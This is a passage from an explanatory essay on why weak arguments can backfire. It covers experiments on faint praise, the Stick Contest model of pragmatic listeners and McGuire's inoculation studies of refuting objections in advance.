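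The researchers also asked participants to choose between $10 for certain and $30 if the Republicans won. People who had read about the endorsement were less willing to gamble. Someone who cares only about average winnings should take the bet whenever the chance of a Republican win is above one in three. That person would take it in either group, since the bet is worth about $16.90 at 56.3% and about $19.40 at 64.8%. But most people want something extra for taking a risk, so a difference of 8.5 points could change some of their choices. The bet is useful mainly because it shows that the endorsement affected people's choices as well as their stated estimates.

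### Forgetting the other causes

Fernbach and colleagues think the endorsement took up readers' attention rather than striking them as bad news. People asked only whether the Republicans will win think of the economy, the president's popularity and the usual losses for the party in power. If they have just read about Frazier's endorsement, they think about that instead, and one Colorado newspaper's support is a poor reason to expect a national victory.

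With invented numbers for the car question, suppose that petrol prices, better batteries and regulation together give a 40% chance that a fifth of cars will be electric, and that the tax credit alone would give a 5% chance. If the causes work independently, the chance that at least one is enough is 1 − (0.6 × 0.95), or 43%, so the credit should raise the estimate by three points. But if reading about the credit makes people halve the chance they give the other causes, to 20%, their estimate is 1 − (0.8 × 0.95), or 24%. They can believe the credit will help and still give a much lower estimate than people who never heard of it.

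*A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* summarises other experiments by Fernbach and colleagues, which support the idea that people forget about alternative causes when they make predictions. Participants estimated how likely a baby was to have a drug addiction if the mother had one, and how likely a baby was to have dark skin if the mother did. The estimates should be higher for dark skin, because a baby can also inherit it from the father, while there are few other ways to be born addicted. But the ratings did not differ significantly. When people reasoned backwards from baby to mother, they did take other causes into account.

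In a similar experiment, participants estimated how likely a patient with depression was to be lethargic. Some also read that she had no other disorder that could cause lethargy. Ruling out other causes should lower the estimate, but it made no significant difference, apparently because participants weren't considering those causes.

Participants in the election experiment can't have thought only of Frazier's endorsement. Someone who did should have put the chance of a Republican House close to zero, but the average estimate was 56.3 percent.

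If this explanation is right, a weak argument could strengthen an opponent's belief even if the opponent infers nothing from its weakness. For example, a Democrat might expect the Republicans to fall short, while a friend disagrees and cites an endorsement in the *Denver Post*. The Democrat then thinks about the endorsement instead of the economy, and becomes surer that the friend is wrong. Unlike the juror, who infers that the defence has nothing better, the Democrat has only lost track of other reasons the Republicans might succeed.

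### Did readers infer that there was nothing better?

Another possible explanation is that readers took the weak evidence as a sign that no stronger evidence existed, an inference that depends on the speaker's motives. Fernbach and colleagues tested this in their second experiment and concluded that it didn't explain their results.

A commenter on *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, an online post about the paper, objected that a good Bayesian should also consider why someone reported the evidence. On that view, the participants responded sensibly and the psychologists were wrong to call their response an error. Participants may assume that whoever wrote the question mentioned the most relevant thing they knew, even though an experimenter, unlike a lawyer, has no client to argue for.

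The tax credit example is also hard to interpret because readers may be reacting to the Senate's choice. A reader who learns that senators settled on $250 might conclude that they don't care much about electric cars and won't do anything bigger. That inference would be reasonable even if a computer had picked the sentence at random. Readers could draw it even if a group rates the sentence as mildly positive by itself, since those people may not have been thinking about what else Congress could do.

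Bhui and Gershman, in *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages*, studied how such background beliefs can reverse the effect of a message. One of their two experiments used the slogan of Avis, a car rental company that claimed to try harder because it was number two. Being second might mean that customers prefer a competitor, or that the staff have something to prove. When the experimenters changed what participants believed about the economic environment, the message's effectiveness changed as a Bayesian model predicted.

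One explanation on the same commenters' page needs no inference about the speaker. People may be content with a belief that rests on a hunch until someone gives them a weak reason for it. They then look for a better reason, can't find one, and lose confidence. This is close to Fernbach's account, except that Fernbach thinks people don't search for other reasons.

McKenzie's finding about unbiased cases supports the explanation based on the speaker's motives, while Fernbach's second experiment supports the one based on neglected causes. The two findings are compatible, because jurors weighing two rival cases have much more reason to think about motives than people answering a survey question about Colorado. As Barnett and colleagues point out, explanations with and without a speaker can both produce the basic effect, so showing the effect again won't decide between them. An experiment would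 have to vary what people expect of the speaker.

### Weak frames in policy debates

Political scientists have found something like McKenzie's result in arguments about policy. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) gave students and other adults competing arguments about managing urban growth and about whether to let an extremist group hold a rally. They called the arguments frames because each presents one consideration as what the issue is about. They had tested beforehand which frames people found strong. Presenting a weak frame against a strong one could push opinion further towards the strong one.

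The circularity of such tests is less of a problem here, because Chong and Druckman could predict from the pre-test that a frame would have little effect, but not that it would have the opposite effect.

An argument can also backfire through framing, which doesn't involve probability. In the housing development example, the listener rates the effect on the economy at +3 with a weight of 0.6 and the effect on the environment at −2 with a weight of 0.4, for an attitude of +1.0. Suppose an opponent's speech about the environment is so silly that the listener takes the whole subject less seriously, and its weight falls to 0.3. The economy's weight rises to 0.7 and the attitude rises to 2.1 − 0.6 = +1.5, even though the listener still expects the same harm to the environment.

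### Opinions a few minutes old

None of these experiments asked people to defend a view they cared about. The jurors in McKenzie's task formed their opinion from the first case they heard and had no personal stake in it. Some participants in the election experiment probably did care who won, but they were only asked to predict the result. Dye introduces the finding as news about the reader's own party, but the average of 56.3 includes both people who wanted a Republican House and people who didn't.

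A strong conviction could either weaken or strengthen this reaction. A lifelong opponent of the death penalty has probably heard most of the arguments for it and should learn little from one more bad one, whereas the juror has heard only one defence. But the opponent, unlike the juror, has a reason to want the other side's arguments to be weak. If that leads the opponent to dismiss decent arguments as poor, they may grow surer after hearing arguments that a juror would have found persuasive.

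## A reference letter and a game with sticks

If a weak argument backfires because listeners expected a better one, it should backfire when the speaker would know the best points for its conclusion and want to make them, but not when the speaker knows little about the subject. Two groups of psychologists have tested this, one with a letter recommending a student and the other with a game about the lengths of sticks.

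### Faint praise from a maths teacher

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, imagine a maths teacher writing a reference for James, a pupil applying to study mathematics at university. The teacher describes him as punctual and polite. Both are good qualities, yet most readers would probably think less of James after reading the letter. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that people expect a speaker to give as much information as the occasion requires, so a teacher who doesn't mention maths seems to be hinting at something he would rather not write down.

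The reader is drawing a conclusion from something missing, which logicians call an argument from ignorance. Many such arguments are bad, like the claim that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. But a traveller who finds no Oxford stop in the timetable for the Cardiff to London train can safely conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because a timetable lists every stop. Most sources are less complete than a timetable, so conclusions from what they leave out are weaker. Someone who has looked for a red sock only in the drawer and the washing machine can be fairly sure that it is lost, but not as sure as someone who has searched the whole house.

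Harris and colleagues put this into Bayes' rule by allowing three kinds of evidence. Let h be the claim that James is good at maths. The teacher may write that he is (e), write that he isn't (¬e), or not mention it (n). If the teacher doesn't mention it, the probability of h becomes

P(h|n) = P(h)P(n|h) / [P(h)P(n|h) + P(¬h)P(n|¬h)].

This is lower than P(h) whenever P(n|h) is smaller than P(n|¬h), that is, whenever the teacher is less likely to leave maths out if James is good at it than if he isn't. The table shows invented figures for a reader who starts out 60% sure that James is good at maths.

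| Who writes the letter | Chance of not mentioning maths if James is good at it | Chance of not mentioning it if he isn't | Reader's confidence after no mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maths teacher who wants James to get in | 0.10 | 0.80 | 16% |
| A tutor who hardly knows him | 0.85 | 0.90 | 59% |
| A teacher who writes only about problems | 0.95 | 0.40 | 78% |

The tutor would probably leave maths out in either case, so the reader learns almost nothing. If a teacher writes only about problems, leaving maths out is a good sign.

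To test the idea, Harris and colleagues gave 95 students at Cardiff University a fictional application from James, with his exam grades, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 whether Newcastle University should accept him to study maths. Some read that James was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart", in a reference from the teacher who had taught him maths throughout his A-level course. Others read the same words from a personal tutor who met him once a term. The rest read the teacher's warm praise of his mathematical ability, followed by the same remark.

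On its own, the teacher's remark lowered the students' ratings of James. The tutor's remark had no reliable effect. After the warm praise, the teacher's remark raised ratings, even though they already averaged 77.5. Lopes's averaging strategy predicts the opposite. Someone who rates James at 77.5 and averages in a compliment worth 60 should lower their rating. Someone who starts at 58, the first group's average, should hardly change it. Harris and colleagues suspect that people average mainly in artificial tasks, such as guessing the contents of a bag of poker chips, where it is less obvious which conclusion a piece of evidence supports.

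The comparison between teacher and tutor is less secure than the rest. The teacher's remark did more damage than the tutor's, but the difference was significant only in a one-sided test, which can only detect an effect in the predicted direction.

The students' comments fit the theory. One explained a lower rating with "He left out lots of information about his ability." At the end, the students estimated how likely the letter writer would be to call James an intelligent and resourceful mathematician, to deny it, or to mention neither, first supposing that he was one and then that he wasn't. Harris and colleagues put each student's estimates into Bayes' rule and compared the results with the student's rating. Among the 62 who had read only the weak remark and answered these questions, the correlation was 0.43, and the model had no adjustable numbers to improve the fit.

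A correlation of 0.43 means that the predictions account for about 18% of the variation in ratings. Harris and colleagues also acknowledge that the students rated whether Newcastle should accept James, while the probabilities concerned whether he was a good mathematician. They offer the result as an indication of the model's potential, not as direct evidence. Some of the agreement may also come from the priors that Bayes' rule starts from, because students who thought well of James at the beginning would tend to think well of him at the end, whatever they made of the letter.

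Only four of the 62 gave probabilities that did not satisfy the condition for faint praise. None of them lowered their rating, but four people are too few to show much. Nearly everyone who read the tutor's letter must have satisfied the condition too, yet their ratings didn't reliably fall. This is consistent with the model, because the condition determines only the direction of the change. The size depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which should be close to 1 for a tutor.

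Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, later developed the model into a general account of when faint praise should backfire and how it relates to other kinds of argument.

The calculation works the same way for an argument against something. Suppose a town's residents believe their old bridge is safe. An engineer who has inspected it and wants the council to close it complains in the local paper that the paint is peeling. Residents should become more confident that the bridge is safe, because an engineer who had found a crack would have mentioned it. If the complaint comes from a neighbour who has never looked under the bridge, their confidence should stay about the same.

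### A listener who allows for the speaker's motives

Students had to decide for themselves how much punctuality matters in a mathematician. Barnett and colleagues wanted a task in which everyone could see how strong each piece of evidence was, and a model of how a listener should treat evidence from someone with a goal.

The model begins with a *literal listener*, who takes evidence at face value. This listener rules out every state of the world that the evidence contradicts and leaves the others in their original proportions:

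P_L0(w|u) ∝ P(w) if u is true in w, and 0 otherwise.

Here w is a possible state of the world, u is what the speaker says or shows, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Then comes a speaker who has this listener in mind. The speaker would like the listener to believe the truth, w, but also wants the listener to believe some favoured conclusion, w*. The value of u to the speaker is

U(u) = ln P_L0(w|u) + β × ln P_L0(w*|u).

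The weight β measures how much the speaker cares about persuading. At β = 0 the speaker only wants to inform. The speaker chooses each u with probability proportional to exp(αU), where α sets how consistently they pick the best option.

Finally, a *pragmatic listener* works backwards from the speaker's choice:

P_L(w|u) ∝ P_S(u|w, w*, β) × P(w).

A listener can apply Bayes' rule by treating the speaker's choice of argument as evidence. A speaker with a good case is unlikely to offer a weak argument, so hearing one can make the listener doubt the conclusion.

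### The Stick Contest

In the game that Barnett and colleagues designed, two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. A judge, who can't see them, must decide whether their average length is more or less than 5 inches. One contestant wins money if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter". Each contestant may show the judge one stick. The judge knows all of this.

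Contestants can't invent sticks, so every stick they might show is equally truthful, and only persuasion affects their choice. α and β therefore merge into a single β, and the contestant arguing for "longer" shows each stick with a probability proportional to P_L0(longer|u)^β. Suppose the sticks are 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches long. At β = 0, the contestant shows each one 20% of the time. At β = 2.26, the value that best fitted people's answers in the experiment, the chances are about 3%, 8%, 23%, 29% and 36%, from the shortest stick to the longest. At β = 100, the contestant almost always shows the 9-inch stick.

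The judge's conclusion depends heavily on which kind of contestant this is. If sticks come in whole inches and every length is equally likely, the chance that the average is above 5 inches is 47% before the judge sees anything. (There is a 7% chance that it is exactly 5.) After one stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", it becomes:

| Stick shown | If the contestant picked it at random | If it is the longest of the five |
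|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 54% | 3% |
| 7 inches | 61% | 20% |
| 8 inches | 68% | 46% |
| 9 inches | 74% | 69% |

A 6-inch stick is weak evidence for "longer" if the contestant picked it at random, but it nearly rules out "longer" if it is the longest stick they had. About 72% of sets contain an 8 or a 9, so a contestant whose longest stick is 6 inches must have a very short set. Even an 8 barely changes the belief of a judge who expects to see the longest stick.

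Barnett and colleagues analysed answers from 723 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. They first imagined being the contestants and chose which of the sticks 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 each contestant would show. Then they acted as the judge, saw a single stick from one contestant, and moved a slider to show which way they were leaning. A score of 50 is neutral, and a lower score means the judge leaned away from the side the stick supported.

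About 67% of the participants expected contestants to lead with their strongest stick. After seeing a weak stick, only an inch past the midpoint, these people gave an average score of 34.7. The other 33%, who expected a stick weaker than the strongest, averaged 50.1 after a weak stick. So the weak evidence effect appeared only among people who expected the best evidence first. An earlier sample of 708 people showed the same split, with an average of 37.5 among those who expected the strongest stick.

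Participants' explanations suggest that many reasoned in the way the model describes. One wrote that "the blue would have shown a longer one if it was there". Someone in the other group assumed that more long sticks were to come, because they had played that way themselves.

If people had been certain they were seeing the longest stick, a 6 should have taken them down to about 3, not 34.7. They may have expected the contestant only to favour longer sticks, which is all that β = 2.26 implies, or they may have moved less than the evidence justified. Turning against the contestant was not an overreaction under Bayes' rule for anyone who expected to see the longest stick.

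### How much the model explains

Barnett and colleagues compared their model with older ones in which people judge evidence against a reference point. They scored the models by WAIC, which rewards fit to the data and penalises flexibility, with lower scores being better. A model with a reference point of zero scored 57.7, while McKenzie's model, which has a more demanding reference point, scored −13.3. The pragmatic model also scored −13.3 when it treated everyone alike. It did better than McKenzie's only when it used people's choices as contestants to predict how they would judge, which lowered its score to −16.4.

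The standard errors on these scores are between 9 and 10, so a three-point lead is weak evidence for the pragmatic model over McKenzie's. The gap between 34.7 and 50.1 is better evidence. If everyone had the same fixed reference point, there would be no reason for people's answers as contestants to predict their answers as judges. A supporter of McKenzie's model could reply that the reference point depends on what people expect of the speaker, and Barnett and colleagues accept that the two approaches are compatible in this way.

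They also note that they measured people's expectations but didn't change them, so the two groups may have differed in some other respect. Carelessness could be one such difference, but both groups did about equally well on checks of attention and consistency. Everyone also played the role of the contestants before that of the judge, which may have led them to think about the contestants' motives when they otherwise wouldn't have. Barnett and colleagues don't claim that people always reason this way unprompted.

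After the first stick, the judges saw one from the other contestant, which served as a counterargument to their first conclusion. In most cases they moved towards the second contestant. But people who had seen a 7-inch stick and then a 4-inch one from the "shorter" contestant became slightly *more* confident that the average was long. This is the same effect McKenzie found with weak alibi defences. Barnett and colleagues call their analysis of the second stick preliminary.

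### Speakers who hold back

Some of the people who expected a weaker stick had reasons for it. One said that a contestant might show some variation "to gain trust", and another wanted to give the impression of having picked a more average stick.

*Stronger evidence isn't always better* (Perfors, Navarro and Shafto, 2018) suggests they may have had a point. In one experiment, 566 people imagined being journalists and chose up to three interviewees to quote, either scientists discussing climate change or voters discussing a local candidate. All but one of the interviewees strongly agreed with each other. Most people included the lone dissenter, and they were just as likely to do so with fifteen interviewees as with five. Another 571 people read articles of this kind. Those who saw only unanimous opinions were much more likely to think the journalist biased, but they were also more confident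 in the claim (82.8%, against 69.0% for readers who saw the dissenter).

Leaving out the strongest evidence therefore protected the journalist's reputation and made the claim less convincing. Perfors and colleagues can't tell whether people included the dissenter for that reason or for another, such as showing the range of opinion. But if listeners think a speaker is holding back to seem fair, they can no longer infer from a weak argument that the speaker has nothing better. A politician who leads with a mild criticism of a rival's budget may be saving the serious one for later.

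### Missing evidence that people overlook

The students who read James's reference noticed what the teacher had left out. But people can also fail to allow for a much more obvious gap. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) shows this with legal disputes. In one case, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest after the manager had him handcuffed for talking to employees on the shop floor. The store replied that the union contract allowed it to restrict such visits.

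Students read the background and one side's arguments, then predicted how many of 20 other students, acting as jurors, had sided with the plaintiff. The researchers told them repeatedly that the jurors had read both sides. The missing arguments contained no new facts and were easy to guess from the background. Even so, students who saw only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, those who saw only the defendant's predicted 9.5, and those who saw both sides predicted 11.3.

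Seeing only one side also made students slightly more confident. When asked for a range they were 90% sure contained the true number, they gave narrower ranges than students who had seen both sides (10.4 votes wide against 11.1). Their predictions were no more accurate, and often less so. In another experiment, where actors played the lawyers on video, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from 2.8 votes to almost 5.

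Asking one question removed much of this bias. Before predicting, some students rated whether the arguments they hadn't seen would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had. The gap between the predictions of students who saw the plaintiff's side and those who saw the defendant's was 7.1 votes without the question and 2.7 with it. On average, the students who answered it thought the unseen arguments would be only slightly weaker. They apparently had a reasonable idea of the other side's strength but didn't use it until asked.

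This is a reason to be careful with the Stick Contest, where playing the contestants first might have had the same effect as Brenner's question. It is less of a problem for the reference letter, because students answered the questions about probabilities only after giving their ratings. Readers can also ask why a teacher chose to leave out maths, but nobody in Brenner's experiments had chosen to leave out the other side. To correct for it, the students had to imagine an absent opponent, which is a different skill from reading a speaker's motives.

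People who mostly hear their own side's arguments are in a similar position to Brenner's students. They may expect poor arguments from opponents, in which case hearing one should hardly change their minds.

### Weak evidence that backfires without a persuader

A weak argument can also backfire because of what it implies about the world. If an opponent of a new bus line complains that it will ruin the local taxi firms, listeners have a reason to think many people will use the bus. Bhui and Gershman studied reversals like this and distinguish them from faint praise, since these reversals don't depend on anything the speaker left out.

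They attribute the reversals to "explaining away", which means that finding one cause for something makes its other possible causes less likely. In their model of the Avis slogan, a car rental company is popular partly because of its quality and partly because of its resources, which pay for advertising. Resources also help to pay for quality. When customers learn that Avis is only number two, they lower their estimates of both its popularity and its resources. Their estimate of its quality then changes by

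[(ca − b)Δr − cΔp] / (c² + 1),

where Δr and Δp are the drops in estimated resources and popularity, a is how strongly resources increase popularity, b is how strongly they increase quality, and c is how strongly quality increases popularity. Take drops of 1 each, with c = 1 and b = 0.5. If money buys a lot of popularity (a = 2), the estimate of quality rises by 0.25, because a poorer company must have earned its customers some other way. If money buys less (a = 1), it falls by 0.25.

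In the experiment, 1,711 people read about two fictional rental companies and a message like Avis's. About 65% said the message made them more likely to choose the second-placed company. When people were told that both companies advertised about equally, so that advertising couldn't explain the leader's popularity, this fell to 55%. Telling people that cars were expensive to maintain, which should favour the richer company, had a smaller and less certain effect.

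Their other experiment concerned good news that looks too good to be true. Suppose that honest reviews match a product's true quality from one to five stars, that half of all products have fake reviews, and that 80% of the fakes give five stars and the rest four. Then a product with five stars has an expected quality of 3.4, and one with four stars 3.5. Bhui and Gershman asked 852 people how star ratings would affect their interest in a pair of earbuds. Higher ratings raised interest less when the website selling the earbuds also made them, and about 17% of people sometimes found the earbuds less attractive with a higher rating.

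Fake reviews are written to persuade, but weak evidence can count against a claim even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (Chikina and Pegden, 2022) illustrates this with a village whose people wonder which of dozens of legendary animals live in the nearby forest. A museum displays whatever the villagers have found. It has clear photographs of some animals and no photographs of others, perhaps because nobody was interested enough to look. It has many blurry photographs of Bigfoot but no clear ones. Bigfoot is less likely to exist than the animals with no photographs, because the blurry ones show that people have been looking hard.

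In their mathematical version, researchers test a hypothesis with weak and strong studies, and run more of both if the hypothesis interests them. The public hears only about the successes. A weak success is more likely if the hypothesis is true, but it also suggests that many people have tested the hypothesis, which makes the absence of a strong success more telling. If interest follows a gamma distribution (a flexible curve for positive quantities), every extra weak success lowers the probability of the hypothesis when

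variance of interest / mean interest > (γ_w − α_w) / (γ_S α_w − γ_w α_S).

Here α is the chance that a study succeeds if the hypothesis is false, γ is the chance that it succeeds if the hypothesis is true, and the letters w and S stand for weak and strong studies. Suppose weak studies succeed 20% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 5% when it is false, and strong studies 90% and 1%. The right-hand side is then about 3.5. (Chikina and Pegden print 3.7, because of a slip in one of the numbers.)

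Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and interest follows the simplest gamma distribution, the exponential, with an average of ten weak and ten strong studies per hypothesis. If the public hears of no successes, the probability falls to 12%. If it hears of one weak success and no strong ones, the probability is 7%, and with two weak successes and no strong ones it is 4%. When the average is only one study of each kind, a single weak success instead raises the probability from 34% to 50%.

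The same argument applies to some popular doubts, such as the claim that astronauts never landed on the Moon. People trying to prove this have examined the photographs for decades, so pointing out another odd shadow reminds everyone how many people are looking and how little they have found.

Chikina and Pegden warn against using their result to dismiss any evidence that someone could imagine improving, since that is nearly all evidence. The result applies only if better evidence would be easy to get and the public would be likely to hear about it. The paradox also disappears if failures become public along with successes. They object to psychologists who treat the weak evidence effect as an error, because a perfectly rational observer could show it. That is true, but it doesn't mean that people who gave lower forecasts after reading about a tax credit had a rational reason to do so.

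### Giving too many reasons

So far the speaker has offered too little. In *The lady doth protest too much!* (2026), Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues looked at speakers who give more reasons than anyone needs. They suggest that arguing takes effort, so people tend not to bother when they expect agreement. A friend who texts that she ordered a takeaway and then gives four reasons for it seems to expect an objection.

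Sixty native English speakers read text conversations in which the sender told a friend about something she had done and gave either four good reasons for it or none. Some actions were minor, like ordering the takeaway, and others were major, like moving to a new apartment. Participants rated how favourably the sender had expected her friend to feel about the action, and how favourably the friend would feel now.

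Participants who saw the four reasons thought the sender had expected a less favourable reaction for minor actions, but not for major ones, where the friend had hinted at wanting an explanation. The reasons made the friend's final opinion more favourable for major actions and made no reliable difference for minor ones. Pulapura and colleagues suggest that for minor actions the reasons helped the sender's case but also raised suspicion that hurt it, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

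In their model, which extends the kind that Barnett and colleagues used, reasons can do more harm than good, but this didn't happen in the experiment. Pulapura and colleagues think the message without reasons may have seemed too short, in which case the most persuasive number of reasons would lie somewhere between none and four. A simpler explanation is that few people need persuading that it is fine to order a takeaway, so the reasons may not have been able to help much.

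The suspicion also depends on the listener not already knowing that the speaker expects disagreement. When two people argue after declaring their views, each knows that the other expects to be contradicted, so neither learns this from a long list of reasons.

### When the listener is right to move the wrong way

A listener who becomes surer of a view after a weak argument against it may be reasoning well under two conditions. The speaker would probably have had a stronger argument if the view were wrong, and would probably have used it. James's maths teacher meets both conditions. His tutor doesn't meet the first, and a contestant who hides a long stick to seem trustworthy doesn't meet the second. The reaction can also be sound without either condition when the argument reveals a fact that favours the listener's view, as the complaint about taxi firms does.

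The conditions suggest that we can distinguish inference from irritation or inattention by giving people the same weak argument from different sources and seeing whether their reactions differ. In the letter and sticks experiments they did, roughly as Bayes' rule requires, though the evidence for the letter is modest and the sticks experiment didn't control what people expected. Fernbach's experiment, which tested whether readers had inferred a lack of better evidence, didn't support that explanation, so we shouldn't extend it to the election forecasts.

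The people in these experiments, like McKenzie's jurors, had no stake in the answer. Someone with a stake may be less careful about who is speaking. A resident proud of the town's bridge might mistakenly find the neighbour's complaint about peeling paint as reassuring as the engineer's.

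## McGuire's experiments on refuting weak attacks in advance

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire studied people who held a belief they had hardly ever thought about. To find out how such a belief could survive a persuasive attack, he showed people a few objections to it, each with a reply, some time before they met a stronger attack. The idea became known as inoculation theory, after vaccines that contain a weakened virus. If feeble objections strengthen belief, people should have become more convinced as soon as they read them, before the stronger attack.

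### Beliefs raised in a germ-free environment

Someone who grows up in a germ-free environment looks healthy but falls ill at the first infection. McGuire thought that beliefs could be vulnerable in the same way, because people avoid hearing objections to them. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) tested this with "cultural truisms", statements that nearly everyone accepts and hardly anyone hears questioned. The four truisms were that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal, see a doctor once a year and have a yearly chest X-ray for tuberculosis, and that penicillin has done great good almost without exception. In earlier tests of such statements, more than three-quarters of students had ticked 15 on a 15-point scale of agreement.

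Students may not have been as defenceless as McGuire assumed. Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, gave psychology students five minutes to write arguments against statements of this kind. They wrote an average of between two and three each, about as many against truisms as against more debatable claims. But inventing an objection on request is different from having already met one and dealt with it.

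### Two days between the defence and the attack

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first experiment in 1961. In one session, students read or wrote material defending several truisms, such as the value of a yearly check-up, supposedly as a test of verbal skill. Supportive material only gave reasons for the belief, for example that check-ups catch illnesses early. Refutational material raised objections, for example that check-ups would swamp the health service or encourage hypochondria, and then explained what was wrong with them. Two days later the students read essays attacking the truisms.

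*Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978) gives the average belief scores. Students who read nothing about a truism scored 12.62 out of 15, and those who read only the attack scored 6.64. Students who read supportive material before the attack scored 7.39, not significantly higher than with the attack alone, while those who read refutations first scored about 10.3. Refutations therefore prevented roughly 60% of the drop in belief, and supportive material about an eighth.

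The attack repeated the refuted objections in a stronger form, so the students may have resisted it simply by remembering the replies. Papageorgis and McGuire tested this in a second experiment, in which some students read refutations of one pair of objections and met a different pair a week later. The attack alone lowered belief from 13.23 to 5.73. Belief fell only to 8.70 when students had first read refutations of different objections, and refutations of the same objections did not protect it significantly better. Learning why one objection fails apparently helped people resist another.

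### Did the refutations raise belief at once?

Researchers can answer this without an attack by comparing people who have just read refutations with people who have read nothing. The table shows belief levels from McGuire and Papageorgis's first experiment, McGuire's single-session experiment with 168 students, and a large replication.

| What people read | First experiment | Single session | Replication |
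|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.62 | 12.44 | 13.13 |
| Support only | 14.3 | 13.48 | 13.38 |
| Refutations only | 13.9 | 11.30 | 12.91 |
| Attack only | 6.64 | 9.94 | 10.91 |
| Support, then attack | 7.39 | 10.54 | 10.97 |
| Refutations, then attack | 10.3 | 12.16 | 11.51 |

Before the attack, supporting arguments produced higher belief than refutations in all three experiments. After the attack, the order reversed. Compared with reading nothing, refutations immediately raised belief by more than a point in the first experiment and lowered it in the other two, though neither drop was statistically reliable. Papageorgis and McGuire's second experiment also found an immediate rise, which its abstract calls "a direct strengthening effect on the beliefs" (quoted in Center for Public Interest Communications, *Inoculation and Prebunking*, 2021).

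In the single-session experiment, refuting weak attacks did not raise belief. McGuire attributed this to his use of truisms, which start so near the top of the scale that they have little room to rise. That can't be the whole reason, because supporting arguments raised belief by a full point in the same experiment.

The best evidence is the replication, *Sixty Years Later*, in which Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) tested 679 students from three Dutch universities in two sessions, two to seven days apart. They used one of the original truisms, about antibiotics, and a new one about the importance of investing in education. They kept each student in the same condition for both topics. In the original experiments, one student might read arguments supporting tooth-brushing and refutations of attacks on penicillin, so the two treatments could have affected each other.

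Belief in antibiotics was about the same with refutations as without (12.57 against 12.39), but belief in education was lower among people who had read refutations (13.26) than among those who had read nothing (13.87) or only arguments for education (13.45). Perhaps reading a 700-word defence of something nobody doubts makes people wonder who doubts it.

These figures may overstate how well the refutations worked. Fransen and colleagues excluded 188 people who scored below 10 on either topic, but they measured those scores after people had read the essays. The exclusion would therefore have removed anyone whom the refutations had led to seriously doubt their beliefs.

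Reading refuted counterarguments reliably protected belief from later attacks but did not reliably raise it immediately. This fits a Bayesian account. Someone who has never heard a word against yearly check-ups learns from the essay that the practice has critics, which should lower belief, and that their criticisms fail, which should raise it. These effects can cancel out, as they did with Richard's disagreement about octopuses and his poor argument for it.

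### Threat, practice, or a feeble opposition

McGuire explained the later protection by threat and practice. Discovering that a belief is open to attack is a threat that makes people want to find reasons for it, while people who read only supporting arguments think they state the obvious and take little in. People also need to rehearse the replies, or at least see them, because they have never had to defend a belief like the value of tooth-brushing.

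The evidence that threat helps people resist an attack is fairly good. In one experiment that Vinson describes, McGuire and Papageorgis warned some students that an attack was coming. After the attack, their belief averaged 11.67, compared with 10.93 for students who weren't warned. The whole gain came from students who had read arguments supporting the belief, apparently because refutations alarmed people enough without a warning.

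The single-session experiment supports the same conclusion. McGuire attacked some beliefs with arguments that the refutations had not covered. Supporting arguments alone left belief about half a point above the attack-only level of 9.94, and refutations alone left it slightly below. If the two effects simply added up, people who read both should have ended about 0.4 points above the attack-only level, but they ended 1.5 points above it. McGuire's explanation was that the refutations made people want reasons for their beliefs, and the supporting arguments supplied them.

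In the first experiment, writing refutations protected the belief less well than reading them. Students who read finished refutations had belief scores of 11.51 or 11.13 after the attack, depending on whether they also underlined the main points. Students who had to write their own scored 9.19 or 9.46, even though they had practised more. Foster reports that about half of those who wrote without an outline produced one argument or none. McGuire thought the writers wanted to defend the belief but lacked the material. A later experiment supports this, since writing worked better than reading when the attack used arguments that the refutations hadn't covered, which made ready-made replies less useful.

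Another possible explanation is closer to the subject of bad counterarguments. Readers who see two objections refuted may conclude that the other side has nothing better, and so discount whatever it offers next. In Papageorgis and McGuire's second experiment, students rated the credibility of the attack on a scale up to 70. The average was 53.7 among those who had read no refutations and 45.2 among those who had read refutations of the objections used in the attack. It was about as low among those who had read refutations of different objections.

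The inference would be poor, because the essay's author was defending the belief and chose which objections to print. People might draw it anyway, but then their belief should rise immediately, and an attack with new arguments should immediately lose some of its force.

Neither happened in the single-session experiment. Belief did not rise, and after an attack with new arguments it was 9.96 with refutations beforehand and 9.94 without. The other experiment found protection against new arguments after a week. McGuire guessed that people need time to think of reasons for a belief they have never had to defend, and a later experiment did find more protection against new arguments after two days than immediately. An impression that critics are feeble should protect a belief without that delay. The threat explanation fits this pattern better, and the lower credibility ratings may only mean that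 students had by then thought of some replies.

None of this rules out a gain in certainty, because the students only marked how far they agreed with each statement.

### Beliefs that people already argue about

McGuire warned against applying the results to controversial beliefs. People who know that others disagree with them don't need a threat to make them look for reasons, so he expected supporting arguments to work better for them. They might even avoid refutations, because these would remind them how strong the objections are.

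The truisms became controversial, or at least debatable. When Vinson tested students on tooth-brushing in 1978, only 20 of 80 answers were at the top of the scale. In a pilot test by Fransen and colleagues, the original truisms averaged between 6.25 and 11.73. In work that Vinson summarises, Burt Pryor and Thomas Steinfatt had found that supporting arguments protected strongly held beliefs as well as refutations did. Pryor's explanation was that people had become familiar with arguments on both sides.

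People have already heard objections to most of the views they defend at Thanksgiving dinner. Someone who has opposed a border wall for years has heard many, including plenty of bad ones, so another refuted objection will hardly surprise them. The same may be true of believers in conspiracy theories, who have often heard weak counterarguments.

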